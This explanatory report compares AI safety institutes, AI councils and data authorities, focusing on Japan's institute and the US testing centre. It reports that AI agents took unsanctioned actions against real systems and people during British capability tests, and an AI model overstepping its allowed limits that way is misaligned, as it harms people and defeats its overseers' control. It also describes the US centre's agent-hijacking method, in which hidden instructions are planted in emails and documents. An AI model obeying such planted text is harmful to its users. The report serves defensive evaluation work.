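# AI safety institutes in government: how they work with ministries, national AI councils and data authorities

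## AI safety institutes, national AI councils and data authorities: what each does

An AI safety institute is a public or government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Most of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that set up such an institute usually have other bodies with responsibilities related to AI. A national AI council sets national AI policy or advises on it. A data authority makes binding decisions about data, including medical records held by a company and land registers that two ministries want to share.

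These bodies differ most in what they produce. An AI safety institute produces test results and testing methods. For example, it might report that a model can plan a break-in to a computer network and explain how the testers established this. A national AI council produces strategies, priorities and decisions about which ministry leads on what. A data authority issues orders, fines and rules. Official names don't reliably show what a body does. The British institute has had "security" in its title since February 2025, and its American counterpart has "standards". In some countries, a single body does two of these jobs.

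AI safety institutes, national AI councils and data authorities share the governance of AI with many other public bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, in a sample that leaves out the United States and China. Ministries (53) and sectoral regulators such as financial supervisors (33) made up more than half. The rest included 21 advisory bodies and 15 data protection authorities. Close to four in five of the 144 existed before they took on AI.

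### From Bletchley Park to an international network

The institutes date back to the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an institute that month. Governments at the summit signed a declaration that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. In May 2024, the British institute published test results covering both fields.

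Japan followed Britain and the United States in setting up an AI safety institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the three together because all were technical bodies inside government that worked only on the safety of advanced AI systems and had no power to regulate. The paper argued that an institute without this power avoids the procedures and politics that come with coercion, and is better placed to work with the companies whose unreleased models it wants to see. It also acknowledged that an agency that both tests and regulates might write technically sounder rules. The European Union gave both roles to its AI Office, which evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act.

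At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the network dates from November that year. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of December 2025, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes Kenya, which did not sign at Seoul, but omits Germany and Italy, which did. The same release announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", and in February 2026 AISI, the British AI Security Institute, described the new focus as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation.

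In practice, the network works on evaluation methods. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it finished its first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks that fit the question and how to handle settings and scoring so that results are comparable. It also covers capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best a model can do, so that a low score reflects the model and not a poorly designed test.

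Sources disagree about how much the network coordinates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an April critique of current AI governance, calls its coordinating function "increasingly nominal" on the ground that the United States withdrew from joint testing. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still takes part in the network. CAISI (2026) reported that it hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and would continue to use the discussions to advocate for US interests and rigorous measurement. These accounts are compatible, because governments that no longer test models together can still agree on how to run a test. The network completed its guidance after the critique appeared. This coordination is weaker than the founders intended, and it does not bind members or developers.

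### What the institutes do

Comparative studies give overlapping lists of the institutes' functions. Araujo and colleagues list research, standards and cooperation, and treat evaluation as part of all three. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) lists evaluation, foundational research and information exchange, and describes the institutes as helping with standards in the course of this work. If information exchange is counted as cooperation, the combined list has four functions: evaluation, research, standards and cooperation.

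Evaluation means running a model through tasks to learn what it can do and where its safeguards fail. In July 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its capability tests. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen such events across ten test runs. One reason for a state to do this work itself, according to Variengien and Martinet, is that some tests touch on national security and only authorised government bodies may handle the information. The weak point is access, which developers mostly grant under voluntary agreements. An institute that can only send a model questions learns less than one that can also inspect its inner workings. Araujo and colleagues also report a more basic objection, that developers can game benchmarks and that testing a model in isolation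 reveals little about its effects in the hospital or bank that will use it.

Research supplies the ideas behind later tests. The British institute, for instance, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A reviewer of a safety case looks for any step in the argument that the evidence does not support, rather than checking a list of passed tests.

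In their standards work, institutes turn methods into procedures that others can repeat. CAISI drafted best practices for automated benchmark evaluations and released the draft for public comment, and the network's 2026 guidance built on it. Kristina Fort, in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), argues that institutes have a role in international standard-setting, partly because they already cooperate across borders, and outlines three models for working with the established standards organisations. Those organisations are slow because they have to be inclusive. An institute can bring them expertise and money, but it can also duplicate their work, a risk that Araujo and colleagues take seriously.

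In an early example of information exchange from June 2024, the AI company Anthropic had the British institute evaluate its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute also received the results. Companies have reason to be wary of such exchanges, since commercially sensitive details about a model may reach the other government along with the findings.

### Two sorts of council, two sorts of data authority

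A council of ministers has different powers from a council of outside experts. Ministers and senior officials control budgets and staff, so their ministries can carry out what they agree on. Professors, executives and campaigners can tell a government things its civil servants do not know, and can embarrass it in public, but nobody has to follow their advice. Many governments want both kinds of council. *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 OECD study, found that EU member states generally combine central leadership, coordination between ministries and consultation with outside groups.

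According to OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 30 of 36 member countries have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector, though this count is a poor measure of the institutions' strength. Czechia's Committee for AI is a permanent advisory and coordinating body. It publishes action plans with projects and performance indicators, so it can notice when a ministry misses its target. Spain's AESIA has a role in law enforcement, supervising both public and private users of AI under the EU's AI Act. Across the survey, oversight bodies gave guidance more than they enforced rules. Schwab and colleagues found that only four of 31 AI-specific bodies had enforcement powers, among them the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in the United Arab Emirates.

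Data authorities differ in whose data they deal with. A data protection authority enforces personal data law against companies and public offices, usually with powers to investigate, give orders and impose fines. It would handle a complaint from someone whose records leaked from an online shop. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data has seventy-two hours to report it to a named authority, and failing to do so can bring a fine. A central data authority manages the government's own data or sets rules on which formats offices use, who may share what with whom, and on what conditions. Two ministries whose databases will not connect would turn to it for help. Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions*, a news report of June 2026, says that 30 of 36 countries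 issue guidance on data-sharing standards within the public sector, but OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) found that data quality management and reuse at scale still lag.

Governments sometimes add AI to a data authority's tasks, or create one body for both. The United Arab Emirates established a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026 and gave it enforcement powers. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, the data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies. The centre used that power for a scheme in which outside bodies certify AI systems. It is the most explicit arrangement of its kind that Schwab and colleagues found.

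### What coordination can mean

Nearly all of these bodies "coordinate" something, according to official descriptions, but the word can mean four different things. The weakest form is sharing information, for example at monthly meetings between ministries. A stronger form is pooling experts. Ministries lend staff to a joint team, so the health ministry, for example, no longer has to hire its own model testers. Agreeing on one position is harder still, because any ministry can hold out. The industry and interior ministries might have to settle what their country will say about open models before an international meeting, for instance. In the strongest form, one body directs other agencies, which have to comply. That body needs a law or the backing of the head of government.

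The effect of a ministry's refusal to cooperate depends on the arrangement. If ministries share information, the others know less. If they pool staff, the team loses a few people. If they must agree, the government may have no position, or one vague enough for every ministry to accept. Only a body with the power to direct ministries can make the refusing one comply.

An institute can contribute to any of these without being in charge of it. It may supply facts that ministries then debate, or take its own priorities from a committee of ministries, as Japan's does. Not every country creates a separate coordinating body. *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, an OECD article of November 2025, notes that some EU states have AI agencies or inter-ministerial bodies, while others rely on a central ministry, which then has to persuade ministries of equal rank. In some states, monitoring of AI policy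 is split among the ministries that run individual projects, and the OECD recorded coordination problems there in its 2025 study.

### A chatbot with two faults

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in a country that has all of these bodies and a data protection law like the GDPR. Within a week, users find that certain prompts make the chatbot repeat names, addresses and diagnoses from other people's conversations. They also find that, with a little persuasion, it helps write software for breaking into hospital networks.

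The data protection authority handles the leak. The seventy-two-hour deadline starts when the company learns of it. The authority can demand the company's records, order it to stop using the data, and fine it. The authority may want technical help, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the model memorised the conversations during training, the company may have to retrain it or filter its answers. If the chatbot fetched them from a badly secured database, closing the database is enough. An institute could tell the authority which happened, if the two are allowed to share information.

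The institute would study the chatbot's help with cyberattacks. To measure how much the chatbot adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine and existing tools, its testers might give the same task to people with and without the chatbot. Schwab and colleagues found this method, called human uplift testing, in only two of the instruments they mapped. The testers would also check whether the company's fixes hold up and whether rival models have the same weakness. The institute can then warn the company, its own ministry and the national cybersecurity agency, but it normally cannot order the company to withdraw the chatbot. The police can pursue whoever attacks a hospital, but only after the attack.

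The council would not handle either case individually. A council of ministers might agree that government offices should stop using the chatbot, or decide which ministry drafts a law on dangerous capabilities. A council of experts might recommend the same steps. The central data authority has a role only if the chatbot was connected to government databases, and it can then change the rules for access to them.

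The leak therefore triggers a legal duty within days, while the arguably more dangerous fault may trigger none. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of their twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Some others, including India, Israel and South Korea, rely on channels built for older regimes such as financial supervision. These channels tend to keep their original reporting criteria, although Israel's anti-money-laundering authority adapted its own to cover generative AI. Under the original criteria, an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to review the readiness of 24 countries. They found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and weaker in evaluation, verification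 and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Five questions for each institute

Whether the cyberattack finding leads anywhere depends on details that an institute's name does not reveal. Five questions bring them out.

1. Who hosts the institute? The host ministry, agency or university usually supplies its staff and money. An institute inside an industry ministry has colleagues whose job is to help AI companies grow.
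2. What is its legal basis? A minister can reshape or close an institute that rests on a ministerial decision. One that rests on a statute takes a vote of parliament to abolish.
3. Who steers it? The committee or office that sets its priorities may sit outside the host, and may want different things.
4. What powers does it have? Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the sample of Schwab and colleagues, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. Formal powers are not quite the whole story, though. The Emirati central bank's guidance on AI is soft law on paper, yet a bank that ignores it risks its licence.
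5. How does a finding reach someone who can act on it? Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped require anyone to send the result to a named authority. The French institute, INESIA, approached the problem from the evaluator's side in a paper for the international network. Its advice, as AISI summarises it, is to work out before testing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step.

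## Japan: an institute steered by twelve ministries

The Japanese government founded its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 14 February 2024. The institute grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, G7 talks on international rules for generative AI that the government had launched nine months earlier. Besides the usual work of a safety institute, J-AISI brings Japanese companies and research laboratories together. *Post Election Japan*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells on policy after the February 2026 election, describes it as an expert body that issues no fines or approvals.

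One agency hosts the institute, but a much wider group of ministries gives it instructions. Some of these ministries have considerably more influence than others.

### Who gives the institute its instructions

The institute's secretariat is part of IPA, a public agency that has changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry supervises IPA, and has shared that role with the Digital Agency since April 2025. The tasks IPA took on in 2025 included investment and debt guarantees in fields such as semiconductors and AI, according to *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (Matano, 2026), a presentation by an IPA executive. The institute is therefore in the same agency as staff who help to finance the AI industry. Those staff have no obvious way to influence the institute's decisions, because the institute's own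 secretary-general holds IPA's only seat on its steering committee.

Government policy reaches the secretariat through the Council of AISI, where senior officials (many of them bureau chiefs) meet with the heads of research organisations. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, runs the Council through its science and technology secretariat. The Council's founding rules, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議設置要綱* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2024), provide for members to consider the government's AI safety policy jointly. They contain no voting procedure, and members settle open points by agreement. The Council passes the policy on to the institute, which reports back on its plans and results.

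A steering committee deals with the institute's own programme. The institute's director chairs it, and the other members, mostly section heads, are more junior than those of the Council. The committee's rules, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (March 2025), give ministries and agencies twenty seats and provide for meetings about once a month.

Between those meetings, a smaller group of secretaries meets about once a week, made up of the institute's own staff and the committee members from four ministries: the Cabinet Office and the ministries for communications, for education and science, and for the economy. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱（案）* (2024), the draft rules of April 2024, did not yet include the education and science ministry in this group. An official at the health ministry or the police hears about the institute's work every month, while an official at the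 economy ministry can comment on it every week, so four of the twelve ministries do most of the steering.

The committee can also create thematic subcommittees. One result is a working group on business uses of AI, set up in March 2025, with more than thirty participating organisations. It has separate teams for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking products against a standard). Companies do much of the work, and ministries attend as observers.

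*Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)*, a July 2026 presentation by AISI Japan, lists all twelve members: the Cabinet Office, the Cabinet Secretariat, the National Police Agency, the Digital Agency, and the ministries for communications, foreign affairs, education and science, health, agriculture, the economy, land and transport, and defence. The Cabinet Secretariat counts once, although its national security and cybersecurity offices both take part. The ministries for health, agriculture, and land and transport were not on the original list but had joined by March 2025.

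The five related organisations are IPA itself, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. All five have signed partnership agreements with the institute, under which they carry out joint research and advise it. Ministries take part through committee seats, joint appointments and secondments, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the Japanese version of the July presentation.

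### From a guide to a piece of software

The institute's best-documented product began with a very general request. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, opened the Council's first meeting in February 2024. She told the ministries that the institute would examine standards and methods for AI safety with its British and American counterparts, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). She did not order a particular test or name a model.

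The institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* lists ten things to check in a system built on a large language model, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. It describes a desired state for each. A robust system, for example, should give stable output even when someone feeds it garbled data or a prompt designed to mislead it. In March 2025 the institute released a revised version that also covers multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. A companion guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

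In the same month, the institute presented both guides to the Council and announced that it would develop tools. Companies had struggled to apply the guides. To run a test, they had to turn a phrase such as "harmful bias" into questions and datasets, which took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. In September 2025 the institute therefore released the AI safety evaluation environment, free, open-source software with test items and data based on the guides.

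A month later it set up a task force to find out what was wrong with the software. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft among the members. The members compared problems from their own businesses, tried the software and noted its faults. The task force also interviewed four experts in law and business practice. About a hundred people attended a public meeting on the work in February 2026, and the report came out in April.

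The most serious problem the task force identified was the lack of clear thresholds. Without them, a company can run the tests and get a score, but its staff can't tell whether the score is good enough to release the product. Members also found too few ready-made datasets for different uses of AI, and wanted the software to handle attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. The experts' suggestions included letting companies use their results as evidence of reasonable care, which would give them a stronger reason to run the tests. The task force left the detailed technical requirements to the following financial year and planned a roadmap, so the software is still some way from a finished standard.

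Ministries are less visible than companies in this work. The published list of task force members names firms, and the software serves businesses that develop or provide AI. A clearer example of use inside government is the institute's March 2025 survey of known attacks on AI systems, which the communications ministry's AI Security Subcommittee adopted as reference material at its first meeting. AISI Japan's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), also describes a closer arrangement with the economy ministry. The two jointly run the secretariat for the study group that updates Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, and version 1.2 came out in March 2026. In both cases, the institute's work entered policy because a ministry was already writing something on the subject and chose to use it.

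### Thirty people

The institute had about thirty staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. AISI Japan compares this with about 60 at the American centre, 60 at the EU's AI Office and 200 at the British institute. The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher who is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. She brings experience from research, software development and a company that uses AI, but she chairs the steering committee while working for another employer.

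At that first Council meeting, Takaichi asked the ministries to help with staff as well as advice. Recruitment has remained difficult. The annual report attributes this to a general shortage of AI specialists, made worse by civil-service conditions that limit what the institute can offer recruits.

Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party made this their main complaint in December 2025. *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an emergency proposal from the party's digital policy group, called for Japan's institute to grow from 30 to 60 people, with the British institute as the benchmark. It asked every ministry to second staff, with several each from those involved in digital policy, and called for the institute to be free to pay more than civil-service salaries. The politicians' larger ambition was for foreign developers to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models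 before release.

The government agreed to part of this within four days. In its AI Basic Plan of 23 December, it promised to roughly double the staff immediately. Takaichi, now prime minister, has gone further and, according to Hogan Lovells, indicated a size comparable to the British institute's 200. The institute still had about thirty staff at the end of March, according to its annual report. Three months is a short time to hire specialists, but in the next version of the plan, in July 2026, the government promised more people without giving a number.

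The annual report contains no budget figure, so the institute's funding is harder to trace than its staffing. The party's proposal asked the government to make good use of the 2025 supplementary budget and then to provide stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, which suggests that the party did not consider the existing funding secure.

Pre-deployment evaluation is also at an early stage, and the institute has so far mainly produced methods for others to use. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and has taken part in joint tests with institutes abroad. But in March 2026 it was still saying that it would start to build an environment for third-party evaluation.

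### The AI Promotion Act and the prime minister's headquarters

The institute was more than a year old when Japan passed its first general law on AI, which lawyers usually call the AI Promotion Act in English. The act took full effect on 1 September 2025 and aims mainly to encourage AI research and use. It requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 provides for government studies, including analysis of cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and the government can follow these up with guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures. Existing laws on data protection, intellectual property and consumer protection continue to apply.

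The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, a national AI council headed by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers. Two bodies support it. The Council for the Promotion of AI Strategy, which is separate from the Council of AISI, brings together officials from across government under the minister for AI strategy, and an expert panel provides outside opinions. The Headquarters monitors how ministries carry out the AI Basic Plan, which the government expects to revise about once a year.

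The plan assigns the institute its main tasks. In addition to the increase in staff, the December 2025 version called for the institute to evaluate AI models technically and establish what risks AI actually poses. The government revised the plan after only about half a year. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a news report of June 2026, attributes the revision to rapid technical progress. The draft revision emphasised cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

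*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the institute a heavier security role. The institute is to evaluate highly capable frontier models to deter threats to national security, and to assess how good models are at cyberattack and defence. It will also collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents, and help write guidelines and international standards, including for AI agents. The institute had only thirty people in the spring, and several of these tasks need staff who can build difficult tests rather than review documents.

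In its annual report, the institute promises technical support for government investigations under Article 16, for example into deepfakes or copyright infringement. It could then establish how a system produced a fake video, and the government could use that finding when it advises the company responsible. This would bring the institute closer to the government's formal powers without giving it any power over the company.

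### The commission outside the room

In June 2023, Japan's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, applied the country's personal information law to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In a public notice, the commission warned the company not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent and asked it to explain in Japanese what it uses personal data for.

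The commission is not a member of the Council of AISI or the steering committee, though both can invite officials from other public bodies, including the commission, to their meetings. It does sit on the broader bodies for AI strategy. The AI Strategic Headquarters' *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), the decision that set up the promotion council, lists the commission's secretary-general among the members. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *AI戦略推進関係省庁会議の開催について* (2024) included the same official in an earlier meeting of ministries on AI strategy.

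The institute and the commission are also connected through the institute's director, who mentions her membership of the commission's roundtable on personal information policy in *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (Murakami, 2025). This gives the two bodies a way to hear about each other's thinking, but a later director may not have the same connection.

The commission's absence is odd, because the institute's definition of AI safety includes privacy and the prevention of inappropriate use of personal data, and privacy is one of the ten points in its evaluation guide. A company could pass the institute's privacy tests and still break the law that the commission enforces, for instance by collecting the data without consent. Some distance may be justified, because if companies start to present their test results as evidence of care, a regulator that helped design the tests might find it awkward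 to reject that evidence. But the commission and the institute could still have regular technical exchanges, and the published rules of the Council and the committee provide only for occasional invitations.

### The institute's explanation of its own structure

Japan's arrangement looks complicated beside that of a country with one responsible ministry, and AISI Japan discusses the differences in its annual report. The institute says that legal and institutional settings vary and that AI safety covers a very wide field, from system security to intellectual property and personal data. It then compares four structures. In the United States, by its account, the State Department, the Commerce Department and the standards agency NIST promote the work jointly. Britain put its institute inside a ministry so that the same organisation could decide on policy and technology. The European Commission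 has one team that handles the law and encourages the use of AI. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy, and the institute investigates evaluation methods and standards on that basis.

This description is brief but useful. However, it does not explain why Japan chose twelve ministries and the UK chose one. AI safety is an equally broad subject in both countries, so its breadth cannot be the reason for the difference.

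The list of partner organisations suggests a more likely reason. Japan already had researchers in computing, communications and industrial technology, but they worked in separate public institutes linked to different ministries. A new institute with a few dozen staff could not replace them, so it needed their help, and including their ministries in its structure was a way to get it. The United States also had to connect a small testing centre with expertise elsewhere in government, and used an interagency taskforce to do so. In Japan, the other ministries contribute knowledge and also help set the institute's priorities.

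The institute argues that it can promote AI safety policy directly because it operates as part of a government agency. Later in the same report, however, it describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose participants work under different information policies and on different systems, and says that the many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. These complaints deserve weight because the institute had little to gain from making them. They also concern tasks that the government has since expanded. Information about a newly discovered vulnerability loses much of its value if several organisations must first work out whether they may share it.

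### What a seat on the committee is worth

Twelve ministries are represented, but the rules give the institute very little authority across the government. The Council considers policy, and the steering committee deliberates on the institute's own work. Neither body's rules oblige a ministry to follow an evaluation or even to respond to one. If a matter before the steering committee requires coordination with a ministry, the secretariat is to ask the Cabinet Office for support.

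The Council's first meeting lasted thirty-five minutes and consisted of two speeches followed by participants' remarks on how they might contribute. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025) covers an hour-long online meeting in March 2025, at which the institute reported on its year and its plans and members commented. Neither set of minutes contains a decision that binds a ministry. These records also suggest that Council meetings aren't where reluctant ministries change their positions. Short meetings alone don't prove that the Council is unimportant, since officials may well settle disagreements beforehand, as they do in many governments.

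The structure clearly provides the first two of the four kinds of coordination, sharing information and pooling experts. It also offers a forum for the third, agreeing on a common position. It does not enable the institute to direct anybody, and authority runs mostly from the ministries to the institute.

Consultation can still be useful, because a section head who has followed the institute's work for a year is more likely to use it when drafting a guideline, as the communications and economy ministries did. Hogan Lovells also expects the institute's approach to affect companies that have no legal duty to adopt it. The firm advises clients to prepare for customers, partners and possibly government programmes that require proof of security and risk assessment. A supplier that cannot provide it may lose a contract without any regulator being involved. The missing thresholds matter here too,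 because this influence depends on the quality of the institute's tests.

To bring the institute closer to the centre of government, the ruling party's politicians proposed that the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI policy, become one of its supervising ministries and share the cost. The office that sets the policy would then be directly responsible for the organisation expected to carry it out. The government agreed that more staff were needed, but the institute's presentation of July 2026 still describes IPA as an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

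Instead, the second AI Basic Plan calls for mechanisms, with the Cabinet Office in the lead, that connect the institute's evaluation results to the rules, guidelines and operations of the relevant ministries. The Strategic Headquarters is to collect information on incidents, technical trends and evaluation, and to encourage ministries to review their own rules in light of it. These reviews are voluntary. The prime minister, who chairs a body of all cabinet ministers, can press for one if she cares enough about the particular finding.

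If the institute discovered that a popular chatbot could help someone break into hospital networks, it could warn the Cabinet Secretariat's cybersecurity office and the police, which both sit on its committee. The health ministry also has a seat, but the 2025 rules assign it to the head of a section for medical research policy. That official would have to take the finding to the colleagues who deal with hospitals, and they would decide how to respond.

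## The United States: a testing centre between the Commerce Department and the White House

The American centre has changed its name twice in three years but has remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. It chairs a taskforce of other agencies, which makes it look more like a coordinator than Japan's institute, which is steered by twelve ministries. But in June 2026 the White House gave other agencies the lead on testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities. According to press reports, the White House has since drawn the centre's senior staff closer to the president's advisers.

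### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, the institute was originally meant to evaluate the capabilities, risks and vulnerabilities of AI systems. It also worked with industry on voluntary standards and best practices. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025 but did not close the institute.

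In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and listed the centre's tasks. The centre became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its national security tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and track international competition in AI.

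Beyond its testing work, the centre was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is largely true of the testing, since the centre still evaluated models under voluntary agreements and worked on standards. But the centre now also had an interest in how its results looked, because its tasks included promoting American alternatives to Chinese models. A foreign government has to bear this in mind when it reads the centre's assessment of a Chinese model.

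The centre's third name came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the following day. By mid-October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

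The centre's tasks barely changed this time. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main difference is that it no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the partner for standards work.

The centre's legal basis is weak. A cabinet secretary set its second name and most of its current tasks by announcement, and its third name followed a presidential order. Neither change needed a vote of Congress, and a later secretary could change the tasks the same way.

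### Inside a standards agency

NIST does not license products or fine companies, and its guidelines are voluntary, which suits a testing centre that depends on developers' goodwill.

The centre is only one part of NIST's work on AI, according to a March presentation to the agency's advisory committee (NIST, 2026). The Information Technology Laboratory develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and works on technical standards. An "enterprise" programme manages the agency's own use of AI, from coding assistants to staff training.

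This division helps to explain why people quote different sums for AI at NIST. The centre itself receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Totals for all of NIST's AI work are larger because they also cover the laboratory and the agency's other programmes. The centre can draw on more than its own budget, however, because other agencies contribute experts and equipment to joint tests.

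The centre gets access to models through two broad types of agreement. Under memoranda of understanding, developers give it privileged access before and after release. The two sides share results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards and the centre can improve its methods. Developers also waive their terms of service for the testers, because those terms normally forbid the attempts to break a model's safeguards that testing requires. In March 2026 NIST listed three such memoranda with frontier developers.

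The centre has research and data agreements with outside evaluators and universities, including the testing organisation METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements give it access to data on how AI is spreading and to private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to prepare for. At least 290 other organisations take part through a consortium. The data company Scale AI is also a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on that partnership's first product, DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry.

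NIST's early memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results and left out other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A developer that has not signed one can withhold its unreleased models from the centre. The centre can still test such a model after its public release, but by then people who might misuse it also have access.

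Some of the centre's most original work concerns AI agents. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and the agent obeys them when it reads the text. To study this, the centre built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic documents. It then developed an automated attacker that tries many hidden instructions, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. The amount of searching it needs before an attack works measures how well a model resists.

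This method addresses a weakness of ordinary security benchmarks, which use a fixed set of attacks and so tend to overstate a model's security. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Using the automated attacker, the centre found Chinese models considerably easier to hijack than leading American ones. The finding suits the centre's promotional task, but other evaluators can try to reproduce a measure based on search effort. The centre has published improved code for testing hijacking.

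The centre gives its results to the developer in confidence and shares findings on national security with other agencies through the taskforce it chairs. A memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, also brings its evaluations into the procurement of AI tools. This may be the centre's most practical form of influence, since a supplier has a commercial reason to fix a fault that could lose it a government contract.

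### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce dates from 20 November 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members. Besides the institute itself, they were:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking
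- the Energy Department, along with ten of the national laboratories that belong to it
- the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

Members contribute specialist knowledge, technical infrastructure and other resources. They develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together, assess risks to national security and run joint red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

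A standards agency could not easily do this alone. If a model gives detailed advice on growing a dangerous virus, a computer scientist would need a biologist to tell whether the advice solves a difficult step or repeats a textbook. Most of the people who can judge answers to nuclear questions work in the Energy Department's laboratories, and they may not be allowed to explain their judgement to anyone without a security clearance.

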